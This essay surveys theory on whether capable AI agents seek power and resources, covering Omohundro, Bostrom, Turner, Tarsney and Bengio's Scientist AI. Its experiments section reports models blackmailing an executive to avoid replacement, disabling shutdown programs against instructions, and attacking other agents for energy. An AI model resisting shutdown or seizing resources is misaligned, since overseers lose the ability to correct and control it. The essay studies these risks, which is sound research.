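Experiments can examine only one network at a time, but a general theorem connecting behaviour to structure would let forecasters draw conclusions about systems nobody has looked inside. Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies an agent-like architecture, which is roughly a model of the world, a set of preferences and a way of using both to choose actions. Alex Altair tried to make the question precise in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024).

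Without further conditions, behaving like an agent does not imply having an agent's structure, because a lookup table like Blockhead's could match any agent for as long as its entries lasted. Altair excludes such tables by limiting the length of a policy's description. He conjectures that a policy must have something close to an agent's structure if its description is short enough and it performs well enough for long enough in a wide range of environments.

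The conjecture is plausible, but the chess examples show why it is hard to prove. The endgame table takes up 18.4 terabytes, but it can be described by the very short program that builds it. The limit therefore has to apply to the running system, or the description will include an optimiser that finished its work years ago. Many systems also fall between tables and agents. Ruoss and colleagues' network is far too small to store every chess position, but it could consist mostly of rules of thumb. A proof would have to show that no compact collection of such rules performs well enough in enough environments.

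*General Agents Contain World Models* (Richens et al., 2025) proves a narrower result. If an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, an observer can work out from its choices how its environment responds to its actions. The agent's policy therefore contains a world model, whether or not anyone designed it to.

The proof uses choices between two goals. Suppose pulling a lever opens a door 70% of the time, and the agent will pull it 100 times. The observer asks the agent to choose between making the door open more than 50 times and making it open 50 times or fewer. A capable agent chooses the first. The observer then raises the number from 50 until the agent switches to the second, which should happen at about 70. The observer can thus infer the probability from the agent's choices without seeing the door.

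The theorem relies on the strong assumptions that the environment has a finite number of states and rules that never change, and that the agent can see which state it is in and get from any state to any other. The agent must also accept every goal in a large family, including long sequences of smaller goals, and achieve each with a probability close to the best possible. Real agents see only part of their surroundings and can make mistakes they can't undo.

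A more accurate model can be recovered from an agent that pursues longer goals. If an event has a probability of one half, and the agent's chance of success is always at least 90% of the best possible, the theorem limits the error in the recovered probability to about 0.24 for goals of 11 steps and about 0.02 for goals of 1,001 steps. It gives no such limit for agents that pursue only immediate goals, and Richens and colleagues show that such agents need not contain a world model.

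We cannot tell from the theorem whether an agent's answers were stored. A gigantic table listing the right action for every goal and situation would meet the theorem's conditions, and the observer could recover the same world model from it. An agent "contains" a world model only in the sense that the information can be extracted. The theorem is still useful for forecasting. If an agent can reliably achieve long and varied goals in an environment where money matters, its policy must reflect how its actions affect its money, even if its designers never taught it about finance.

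## Judging whether a capable agent will keep acquiring resources

An agent may know exactly how its actions affect its money and still not try to get more. Most accountants could work out how to embezzle, but few do. The fear that a capable AI would show less restraint comes largely from an argument that Omohundro presented in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom refined in 2012.

### The argument, premise by premise

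Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, warns that unless its designers took great care, a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off, break into other computers to copy itself, and steal resources. It could do this even without malice, because space, time, matter and energy help with almost any goal, and a robot that cares only about chess has no reason to avoid hurting people to get them. The 2013 article on Self-Aware Systems adds that such systems would take other people's resources "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". They would also try to use their own resources better. For the chess robot, improving its search program would take effort once and help in every later game, so it would want to do this early.

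Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, uses "drives" to mean tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, finds the word misleading because it suggests an urge. People don't have an urge to file tax returns, but they file them to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other goals.

Combining the two versions gives roughly this argument:

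1. The agent has a final goal, something it wants for its own sake, that concerns the future. (Goals)
2. A highly competent agent could have almost any final goal, so its competence is no evidence that it has human scruples. (Goals)
3. For most final goals, more resources would improve the agent's chances or let it achieve more. (Goals)
4. The agent realises this and can work out how to get the resources. (Competence)
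5. By the agent's own standards, the resources are worth more than they cost to get. (Both, because competence lowers the cost, while goals determine what counts as one)
6. This stays true however much the agent already has. (Mostly goals)

The first five premises imply only that the agent will acquire some resources. It needs the sixth to keep acquiring them.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which is the sense the fourth premise requires. He expects more intelligent agents to be more predictable in this one respect, because they are more likely to notice what would help them.

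Omohundro also argued that self-improving systems would come to behave like the ideal agents of economics, which maximise expected utility. An agent that preferred Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis would waste energy driving in circles, so it would have a reason to correct its preferences. Bostrom is more cautious, because an agent that doesn't expect anyone to exploit its inconsistencies may lose little by keeping them. The argument may not need perfect consistency, since the fifth premise may hold for an agent that weighs gains and losses only roughly.

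Bostrom defends the sixth premise for an AI with very advanced technology and no serious rivals. Such an AI could build one space probe that copied itself and gathered resources from other star systems, so expanding to each further system would use almost none of the resources the AI already had. Even if the AI cared only about its home planet, it could use the extra resources to compute better plans for the planet and defend it better. Caring less about the distant future would not stop it, because it would discount the resources each new probe would use in the future as heavily as the future benefit. But Bostrom accepts that expansion may take more resources than it is worth for agents without such technology, and that rivals may already hold the available resources.

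### One agent, four stopping points

Suppose an agent with r units of some resource succeeds at its task with probability 1 − 2^(−r). Each unit halves the remaining chance of failure:

| Units held | Chance of success | Gain from the last unit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.9375 | 0.0625 |
| 5 | 0.96875 | 0.03125 |

An agent that cares only about its chance of success never stops acquiring resources. The fiftieth unit improves that chance by less than one part in a quadrillion, but the agent still takes it because it has no other goal to weigh against that gain.

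Now suppose success is worth 1 to the agent and acquiring each unit subtracts 0.1. The third unit adds 0.125, which is more than 0.1, but the fourth adds only 0.0625, so the agent stops at 3. An agent content with a 0.9 chance of success stops at 4 units, the first point at which its chance is at least that high.

A fourth agent wants to calculate as many digits of pi as it can, and each unit of computing time produces another million. Its achievement grows in proportion to r, so the thousandth unit is worth as much as the first. If a unit is worth more to the agent than what it gives up to get that unit, it never stops acquiring computing time.

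All four agents are equally competent, in the sense that each would get the same results from the same resources. We therefore could not predict which of them would try to acquire more by measuring what they achieve with a fixed amount.

The second agent stops only because the price stays at 0.1. If the first unit cost 0.1 and each later unit cost half as much as the one before, every unit would be worth five times its price, and the agent would keep acquiring them forever at a total cost below 0.2. This is Bostrom's point about the probes. A forecaster therefore has to consider how the price of resources will change as well as what the agent wants.

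### Contented agents and milder optimisation

Bostrom argues that an AI could keep acquiring resources even if its goal were modest, such as making 32 paperclips. After making them, an agent that maximises expected utility could use extra resources to check that there really were 32 and that each met the specification, and then check again. Each check would help less than the last, but the agent would keep testing, and keep acquiring resources for more tests, unless another action had higher expected utility.

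This agent has a limited goal but always wants to be more certain of achieving it, so it resembles the first agent in the example. The agent that is content with 0.9 accepts some doubt. Reasonable caution might lead it to gather more than four units, but it would still stop. Suppose there is a 30% chance that thieves will take half of its stock before it starts work. With four units, its overall chance of success is then 0.7 × 0.9375 + 0.3 × 0.75, or 0.88. A fifth unit raises this to 0.93, which is enough.

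A contented agent may also acquire too much by accident. A plan that gathers a thousand units also gives more than a 0.9 chance of success, and an agent that accepts any good-enough plan has no reason to reject it. Its choice then depends on which plans it considers first.

Jessica Taylor proposed a more careful kind of moderation in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantilizer starts with a range of ordinary actions, such as those a human assistant might take, each with a probability. It ranks them by expected utility, keeps the best ones that make up, say, a tenth of the total probability, and picks one of those at random according to their original probabilities. Suppose the assistant would take an action that seizes resources harmfully one time in a million. A maximiser might choose such an action every time, but the quantilizer would choose one at most once in 100,000 times, because keeping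 a tenth of the probability makes any action at most ten times as likely.

In Yudkowsky's terms, choosing from the best tenth of actions guarantees at least 3.3 bits of optimisation relative to the assistant. Choosing from the best millionth would guarantee 20 bits, but it could also make the one-in-a-million harmful action certain. The protection also weakens over a series of choices. If a quantilizer makes ten choices, each from the best tenth, a particular sequence of actions could become up to ten billion times as likely as it was for the assistant. Taylor's method therefore suits occasional tasks that are only somewhat beyond the assistant's ability, and building a powerful agent that runs for months would need a different method.

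### Turner's theorems

Bostrom's third premise is about "most" goals, but there are infinitely many possible goals, so it isn't obvious how to count them. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives one way to do so.

Suppose an agent is at a fork. The left branch leads to one final state, in which the agent is switched off. The right branch leads to three final states, and the agent can choose among them. We don't know what the agent wants, so we draw a reward for each of the four states independently from the same distribution. Ignoring ties, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. Three of the four states are on the right, so an agent that cares only about where it ends up will go right with probability 3/4.

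Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. For a state s, they measure it as

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the highest total reward the agent can expect from s onwards, R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that reduces the value of later rewards. The average is over the reward functions the agent might have. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can no longer affect its present state, and the fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as the agent becomes more patient. If the rewards at the fork are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the left branch has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and the right branch has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

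The general theorems don't need independent rewards. They take any reward function and shuffle which states get which rewards. If one set of options contains a copy of another, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the larger set as the smaller one. The main assumptions are:

- The world has a finite number of states.
- The agent can always see which state it is in.
- It acts optimally for its reward function, which depends only on the states it visits.
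- For the main result about avoiding shutdown, it cares about its average reward over an unlimited future.
- "Most" reward functions means most shuffles, with every shuffle counting equally.

The agent's choice depends heavily on how patient it is. If each branch began with one intermediate state and the agent cared only about its next reward, it would be equally likely to choose either branch.

The theorems also aren't about resources as such. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents which care enough about the future will tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. They give an example in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. They also point out that AI designers try to choose good rewards, which may be hard, rather than choosing them by shuffling.

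A trained agent need not want the reward that its developers used in training, as Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Reward changes a network during training, but the network may end up pursuing something else or nothing in particular. A theorem about agents that maximise reward may therefore not apply to the agents that training produces.

### Agents that can be pointed at different goals

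In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) drop the assumption that the agent acts optimally. They consider any decision-making method with adjustable settings, such as the rewards for different outcomes. Suppose a game of Pac-Man can end with a ghost killing the player, with a cherry or with an apple, and these endings have rewards of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death is best in two of the six possible orders, and in both, swapping its reward with the cherry's or the apple's makes survival best.

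A decision procedure is retargetable, in their sense, if such swaps can move it from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one. If every setting that favours the smaller set can be turned into n different settings that favour the larger, then at least n times as many settings favour the larger. At the fork, n is 3, which again gives three-quarters.

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game about exploring a temple for treasure. The first room contains a key, and a sword lies a few rooms away. A learning program that can explore those rooms will fetch the sword if it has the higher reward, so swapping the two rewards can make the program leave the first room. DQN, a program from 2015, never learned to leave that room, so rewards outside it could not affect its behaviour. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more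 retargetable, because people want methods that can train an AI for many tasks. Competence would then make power-seeking more likely by making a wider range of goals achievable.

Their theorem also covers a program that picks one of the four final states at random, ignoring all rewards, and an agent that picks at random among the states it considers good enough. Both also end up on the right three times in four. The random program isn't seeking power in any ordinary sense, so the theorem can predict where a system will end up, but it gives no reason to think the system would resist if someone blocked its way.

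Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, also challenges the counting itself by imagining that the switched-off state is replaced with "Dreamland". This is a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland added twelve final states on the left of the fork, the best of the fifteen would be on the left 80% of the time. By the same reasoning as before, most agents would then choose Dreamland, and the danger would be easy to avoid.

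One could reply that a sensible agent would see that the dreams are all much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad finds this plausible but points out that the reply undermines the original argument, which gave each state its own independent reward. He seems right. The result depends on how the observer lists the outcomes, as did the score of the agent that printed the smallest number it could. The theorems are more convincing when the extra states differ in ways that people or AI systems plausibly care about, as the things money can buy do.

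### From useful to worth pursuing

Thorstad separates three claims: that power would help an agent achieve its goals, that the agent will pursue power, and that it will pursue enough to disempower humanity permanently. In Thorstad's example, money would help most people with most of their goals, yet few of them rob banks. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because agents have several goals and won't always sacrifice the others for power. The third needs even more support, since an agent may want some power without wanting nearly that much.

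The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow draws a similar distinction in *Instrumental Divergence*. A billion dollars would help him, but he won't try to become a billionaire because of the time it would take and the likelihood of failure. People sometimes answer that a superintelligence would face much lower costs in acquiring wealth. Gallow objects that a cost is something an agent doesn't want to bear, so this answer already assumes something about what the agent wants. For example, an AI whose only goal was to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay the delivery if it stopped to hoard resources.

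Gallow then supposes that a superintelligence's desires are random and asks which choices become more likely. In a single decision with no later ones, the agent is as likely to prefer any one action to another as the reverse, whether or not the action involves resources. But Gallow does find three biases:

- The agent favours actions that leave less to chance. An action with a certain result is more often either the best or the worst available, while one with many possible results tends to be average.
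- In many simple cases, it prefers to keep its present desires.
- It favours choices that leave it more choices later. Suppose it can take today's prize or wait for one of three others. It will wait three times in four, as at the fork.

Gallow denies that the third bias amounts to a drive for resources or survival. For example, an agent may prefer playing Russian roulette to stopping now if it gets another choice after each round it survives, because playing leads to more choices.

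Resources are useful mainly for what an agent can do with them later, so this analysis, which models a single decision, leaves out most of their value. Whether the third bias favours acquiring resources depends on how much they widen the agent's later choices. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defines power in terms of these later choices. In Tarsney's model, each position gives the agent a set of "lotteries" it can bring about, meaning probability distributions over final outcomes. One position gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more.

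An agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose such a position. If the extra power lets the agent improve its odds whatever it wants, as money or computing time roughly does, then every agent that prefers some outcome to another will choose it. Gallow would call this trivial, since birthday candles are also useful to anyone who can have them without giving anything up. Tarsney replies that an agent with a reason to want more power will also give up a little, or take a small risk, to get it.

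The two views are compatible in the stopping example. The fourth unit improves the agent's chance of success, so any agent with this goal would take it if it were free, as Tarsney's theorem explains. The agent declines it at a price of 0.1, as Gallow would expect. We can't use random goals to predict what a particular agent will pay.

Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6. An agent that wants only to avoid one outcome always succeeds in the first position and succeeds five times in six in the second. An agent that wants only one outcome succeeds a third of the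 time in the first and half the time in the second. The better position depends on the agent's goal, so neither simply gives more power.

The exception is near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty, which would attract most agents that maximise expected utility. An AI with a good chance of gaining such power might accept large risks to get it, unless it could already expect to do well without it. Tarsney thinks the argument may predict relatively little in a world of many strong competitors. It also matters whether one agent's power reduces another's. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept any suggestion, they all have complete power over the toppings. Agents have reason to compete for power when they want different things and won't give way.

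### Definitions that settle the answer in advance

Some accounts of intelligence imply by definition that intelligent systems keep their options open. In *Causal Entropic Forces* (2013), Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer propose a physical force that pushes a system toward states from which it has the widest variety of possible futures:

force = T × the gradient of S

S is the entropy of the paths the system could follow over a set period, which measures how many paths there are and how evenly the probability is spread among them. The gradient is the direction in which S rises fastest, and T sets the strength of the force. In simulations of systems that had been given no goal, a particle in a box moved to the middle, and a cart swung a hanging pole upright and kept it balanced. In another, a disc used a second disc as a tool to release a third from a tube.

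At the fork, the left branch has one path and an entropy of zero. The right branch has three equally likely paths and an entropy of 1.58 bits, so the force always pushes right. Turner's agents go left one time in four, when their goal ranks being switched off highest. A system that follows the force will try to preserve its options, but only because Wissner-Gross and Freer defined the force that way. Its behaviour is no evidence that an AI with a goal of its own would do the same. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis objected at the time that intelligent people often give up options deliberately, for example by getting married.

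Müller and Cannon's objection is also about definitions. They say the risk argument switches between general and instrumental intelligence. They take general intelligence to include the ability to reflect on one's goals, so a machine that could do everything people can would be able to ask whether paperclips were worth making.

The numbered argument avoids the ambiguity, since its fourth and fifth premises require only skill in choosing means. That skill could include a thorough understanding of people and ethics, since both would help an agent manipulate people. Bostrom adds that even if moral truths motivate everyone who fully grasps them, a system could be superb at planning and still be unable to grasp them. An agent that reflects on its goals also has to judge them by some standard, and by the standard of its present goals, it will usually have reason to keep them. Bostrom lists exceptions,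 such as an agent that might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others would trust it.

The numbered argument is therefore not ambiguous, but it leaves open whether the AI systems people actually build will lack scruples. Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and explained why this would be wrong. This is some evidence that language models don't pursue a badly worded goal by any means available. But answering a question decently is much easier than acting decently when that means failing at a task.

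### Experiments on language models

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested 16 leading models in simulated office jobs. In one scenario, a model managing a company's email learned that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Some models wrote that blackmail was unethical and then did it, so Thorstad's conversation is weak evidence of how a model will act. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict between the model's goal and the company's, the models hardly ever misbehaved. This suggests that the threat or the conflict, and not just the opportunity, led to the blackmail. However, the scenario was contrived and left the models few other ways to prevent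 the replacement.

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) of Palisade Research gave models a series of simple mathematics problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, the models learned that the computer would shut down before they could finish. Several, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled the shutdown program, even when explicitly instructed not to interfere with it. In the most extreme case, this happened in 97% of runs. Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind examined an earlier version of the experiment and suspected that the models were confused about which instruction mattered more. When they told the models that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, the models they tested stopped resisting. Palisade later ran tests with clearer instructions and still found resistance in some models, so confusion probably explains much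 of the behaviour but not all.

Masumori and Ikegami (2025) studied resources more directly. They placed language-model agents in a simulated world where each needed energy to stay alive and could gather it, share it, reproduce or attack others. Nobody told the agents to survive. When energy was plentiful, they reproduced and often shared. When it was extremely scarce, the strongest models attacked other agents in over 80% of cases. In another test, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure. Compliance fell from 100% to 33% when the route crossed a deadly poison zone. These agents may have been pursuing survival as a means to something else, or they may have been imitating the many stories and games in which characters fight over food.

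Small changes to a prompt can greatly change how often a model pursues instrumental goals. He, Li and colleagues (2025) wrote scenarios that tempt a model to copy itself, avoid shutdown or pursue other such goals, and used a second model to judge the responses. Hoscilowicz (2026) used these scenarios to test Qwen3-30B, an openly available Chinese model. The model showed the behaviour in about 82% of cases when a short addition to the prompt encouraged it, and in about 3% when the addition discouraged it. It was equally competent both times. The result is encouraging for careful users, but a careless or malicious user could easily bring the behaviour back.

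Few experiments test whether a model stops when it has enough. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave language models long simulated tasks in which they had to keep a quantity close to a target. The models often did this correctly for a while, then began increasing the quantity without limit, and usually didn't recover. They had shown that they understood the target, so the failure seems to come more from a habit of treating more as better than from a plan to gather resources. Such a habit could make an AI keep acquiring resources even if stopping would better serve its stated goal.

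## Systems built to predict or to gather knowledge

An AI system that only makes predictions is hard to classify. It may be a store of knowledge, like the endgame table, or an optimiser whose goal is accuracy. If it is an optimiser, it could benefit from more money and computing time, like many other optimisers.

### One target for predictors, many for steering

Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, from the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that predictions can be scored objectively, but that nobody can judge steering without knowing the destination.

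Suppose an AI thinks the sky has an 80% chance of being blue and a 20% chance of being grey, and it is right about those chances. If its trainers reward it with the probability it gave to the true answer, stating 80% earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68 on average. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.64, which leaves out the second term.) Stating 100% earns 0.8, so this reward would teach the AI to exaggerate. If the trainers use the logarithm of the probability instead, honesty does best:

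| Stated chance of blue | Average probability score | Average logarithmic score (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 70% | 0.62 | −0.76 |
| 80% | 0.68 | −0.72 |
| 90% | 0.74 | −0.79 |
| 100% | 0.80 | minus infinity |

The last score is infinitely bad because the AI gave a grey sky zero probability, and the sky is sometimes grey. The logarithmic score is minus the number of bits an ideal code would need to record the true answer, so compression can measure prediction.

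Some other scores also reward honesty, but only the logarithm gives the same total however the trainers divide up a question. If the AI gives an 80% chance of a blue sky and, given a blue sky, a 90% chance of dry ground, it gives a 72% chance of both. The logarithms of 0.8 and 0.9 add up to the logarithm of 0.72, so the total is the same whether the trainers ask one question or two.

Two systems that start with the same information will therefore tend to agree more as their predictions improve. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine AIs that predict the view from a webcam pointed at the sky. The good ones will predict blue, grey or black, not plaid, whatever methods their designers used. More data and computing power may correct the mistakes that remain.

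Steering has no shared target of this kind. Two opposing generals may be equally skilled, and becoming more skilled won't make them want the same result. Yudkowsky and Soares support the distinction with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which says, roughly, that an agent that pursues some outcomes over others either wastes opportunities or acts as though it had probabilities and a utility function. Evidence can show that the probabilities are wrong, but not that the utilities are.

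Mixing beliefs with desires leads to bad decisions. In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are probably sour. If he sticks to this belief, he will turn down the grapes even when a rabbit offers to fetch them for almost nothing.

### Experiments and lines of thought

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a superintelligence built only to predict could be trusted, because making good predictions also involves steering. To predict the physical world, a system may need new theories and experiments to test them. Running an experiment can mean changing plans, as when someone halfway through building the apparatus realises that it needs stronger magnets. Even choosing what to think about next is a kind of steering, since it means picking the right tool for the problem.

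This seems right, but these two kinds of steering have different consequences for resources. A system that chooses its next thought can use computing time its operators have already provided, as a chess program does when it picks a line to examine. But it will acquire stronger magnets only if it gets to decide what equipment to buy. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that the same skill serves both purposes, because a system that can spot a gap in its argument can also notice that it is short of processors. But noticing a shortage does not by itself give the system the ability to fix it, or a reason to.

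### The Scientist AI proposal

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern neural networks, wants to keep prediction and steering apart by design. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts the world without pursuing goals in it. They define an agent as something that observes its environment and acts in it to achieve goals, and they say that agency comes in degrees, depending on three things:

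- **Affordances** are the actions available to a system. A person whose whole body is paralysed has none, however intelligent they are.
- **Goal-directedness** means preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal.
- **Intelligence** is the ability to acquire and use knowledge, which includes learning, remembering and reasoning. Knowledge here means knowing how the world works.

Bengio and colleagues claim that an AI can threaten human control only if it has intelligence, goals and the ability to act. Scientist AI is supposed to be highly intelligent but have no goals and only one kind of action, outputting a probability.

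Bengio and colleagues define goal-directedness in terms of preferences, whereas MacDermott and colleagues measure how well a goal predicts behaviour. Under the first definition, a classifier trained with the logarithmic score is not goal-directed, but one whose trainers give double weight to one answer does have a preference. Suppose a scan has a 20% chance of showing a tumour. The ordinary classifier should output 20%. If its trainers count tumours double, its best answer becomes 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.8), or 33%. This is a preference only in a very limited sense, because the weighting shifts the classifier's output toward one answer but gives it no plan to bring about more tumours, or more of anything else.

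Scientist AI has two parts. A world model proposes theories of cause and effect that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions of the form "How likely is Y, given X?" Bengio and colleagues compare this to Go, where the rules fit on a page of code but playing well takes a large neural network. The world model learns the rules, and the inference machine learns to work out their consequences, partly by training on examples the world model generates.

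The system is meant to average over theories instead of choosing one. If two theories fit the data equally well and are equally simple, but mixing two chemicals is safe under the first and has a 40% chance of causing an explosion under the second, the system should report a 20% chance. With many ordinary training methods, a network could settle on the first theory and report almost no risk.

Several further measures are meant to separate understanding from acting. The system trains on a fixed set of data, so it can improve its score only by changing its own parameters, not the world. Each question should have one correct probability, which leaves the system no freedom to choose an answer because of its effects. The system starts over with each question, so it can't carry a plan from one to the next. Users can also ask what would happen if nobody ever saw the answer.

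To address the problem of experiments, Bengio and colleagues would have the system propose them and people carry them out. The system would favour experiments with a high expected information gain, meaning those whose results should most reduce its uncertainty about which theory is true. Suppose it considers two theories equally likely. If one theory gives a positive result a 90% chance and the other gives it a 10% chance, the expected gain is about 0.53 bits. If both give it a 50% chance, the expected gain is zero, although the result is just as hard to predict as in the first case.

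They also describe ways agency could return. A system that tried to maximise the long-term accuracy of its predictions might try to make the world more predictable. Some predictions also make themselves true. If a trusted AI gives a bank a 90% chance of failing, customers may rush to withdraw their money and cause it to fail, whereas a forecast of 2% might keep them calm. Either forecast could prove accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which to give. And a user could build an agent by repeatedly asking the system what an agent would do next, carrying out the answer and reporting the result.

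That last route matters most for resource acquisition because it requires no flaw in the predictor. A program that carries out whatever it reads could act on an accurate answer to "What would someone who wanted a million processors do now?" The combined system could then gather processors as effectively as an agent with its own goal, even though the predictor would still have no goal.

### What Bengio and colleagues have added since

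Bengio founded LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build such a system, with $40 million from philanthropic donors, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026). The theory is further along than the system itself. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out requirements for the predictor but gives no finished method for some of its components.

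One of these components labels the training data. Most text comes from people who want things, and a system that learns to imitate them may pick up their drives. The labels therefore record who said what. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that says its product is safe. The training data would record that the company said this on a certain date, and the predictor would have to judge separately whether the product is safe.

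The central requirement is "consequence-invariant" training, in which nothing may favour a predictor because of the effects of its answers. The predictor may learn to forecast those effects, but its developers must not reward it for them or use them to choose between versions. If the developers later observe what an answer led to, they may add that outcome to the data for a future training run as another fact to explain.

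Bengio and colleagues use the same point to answer the objection that accuracy is a goal like any other, and so gives a capable system reason to acquire resources. In their view, training on fixed data never rewards a predictor for getting more computing power or influencing what happens, so it doesn't favor predictors that try. This answer works for the training program. But a company that keeps the predictor its customers like best is also selecting for consequences, so the requirement would have to cover the company's choice of products as well as its code.

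The 2026 design also covers lines of thought. A learned component called the Explainer generates statements that might help with a question, such as the outline of a proof, and the predictor estimates how likely each one is. The design puts any further agency, such as searching a database, in ordinary code that people can inspect. This code also uses the predictor to estimate the risk of harm, and withholds an answer if releasing it would raise that risk too much. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the harms to guard against include the concentration of economic, computing or political resources in a single actor, which could be the system itself.

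Training might still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Their main theorem limits the chance of this to C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained networks with about the same error, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

Nobody can calculate either number in practice, so the theorem is only as convincing as the reasons to think both are small. Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. To let severe harm come to 100 users, it might have to misjudge 100 replies to each, or 10,000 in all. If one predictor in a hundred made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, only one in 10^20,000 would make them all. They stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem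 doesn't assume independence. That matters because one flaw could cause all 10,000 mistakes. If one predictor in a thousand classified any kind-sounding reply as safe, R could be about one in a thousand.

Their formal definition also has a gap, as they point out. In one example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the predictor's published forecasts influence which way it goes. The definition rules out a predictor that always draws the number toward 5, because such a predictor would have to treat 5 and −5 differently, but it allows one that always draws the number toward 0.

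Other researchers have treated Scientist AI as one layer of protection or as a basis for further work. *AI Safety* describes it as complementary to checks on the whole system. *AI and World Models* (2026) proposes an "Engineer AI" that would use a similar world model to prove that a device is safe enough, and ordinary software would check the proof. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that most attempts at safety by design either avoid neural networks or differ greatly from the usual method of training leading models. This is a practical weakness because a company with a working method needs a strong reason to abandon it.

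### What would settle the disagreement

Both sides accept that good prediction involves optimisation. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that "Planning and reasoning are essentially optimization problems". They disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares about whether developers can limit the optimisation to finding accurate answers and leave decisions about the world to people and readable code.

Developers could train one system only on fixed data and another on the results of its own actions, give both the same computing power, and ask them which new drugs will work. If the fixed-data system kept up, with people running the experiments it proposed, this would support Bengio. If it fell far behind until its developers began training it on the results of its own actions, this would support Yudkowsky and Soares. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that training a system on the results of its actions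 would reintroduce the pressure they want to remove.

The pattern of a predictor's errors would also be evidence. If it were accurate on most subjects but kept overestimating how much a larger computer would improve its forecasts, that is the error we would expect from a system with a hidden interest in getting one. It could also have learned the exaggeration from companies that sell computers, so the researchers would need to check whether its other errors would also help it get a larger computer. If its errors showed no consistent bias, even on questions where an answer could bring it more computing power, that would give some support to Bengio's side.

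As a further test, Bengio and colleagues suggest training many predictors from random starting points and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar error. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but the claim could still be false if researchers found none. Untrained networks that happen to predict well are extremely rare, so ordinary sampling can't show what share of them is dangerous.

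### Agents that want to know

Scientist AI is supposed to have knowledge but no goal of acquiring it. By contrast, the only goal of the knowledge-seeking agent in Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) is to explore its world as well as possible, and it needs no teacher to reward it. Orseau places it halfway between AIXI and Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives shorter ones more weight.

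The agent also begins with a weighted list of programs, each describing a possible world. Every observation rules out the programs that would have produced a different observation. The agent's utility is minus the total weight of the programs that remain, so it does best by ruling out as much weight as it can.

Suppose the agent considers three possible worlds, with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and can open one of three doors. The left door has the same thing behind it in all three worlds, so opening it rules out nothing and leaves a total weight of 1. The middle door has a cat behind it in the heaviest world and a dog in the other two, so opening it leaves a weight of 1/2 whatever the agent finds. The right door has something different behind it in each world, so opening it leaves a weight of 1/2 half the time and 1/4 the other half. That average of 3/8 is the lowest of the three, so the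 agent opens the right door.

Orseau explained the appeal of making knowledge an agent's goal in an interview, Muehlhauser's *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013). Such an agent can't fake new knowledge the way it could fake a reward, because it already knows whatever it would make up. It also doesn't have to choose between exploring and using what it has learned, since its only goal is to explore.

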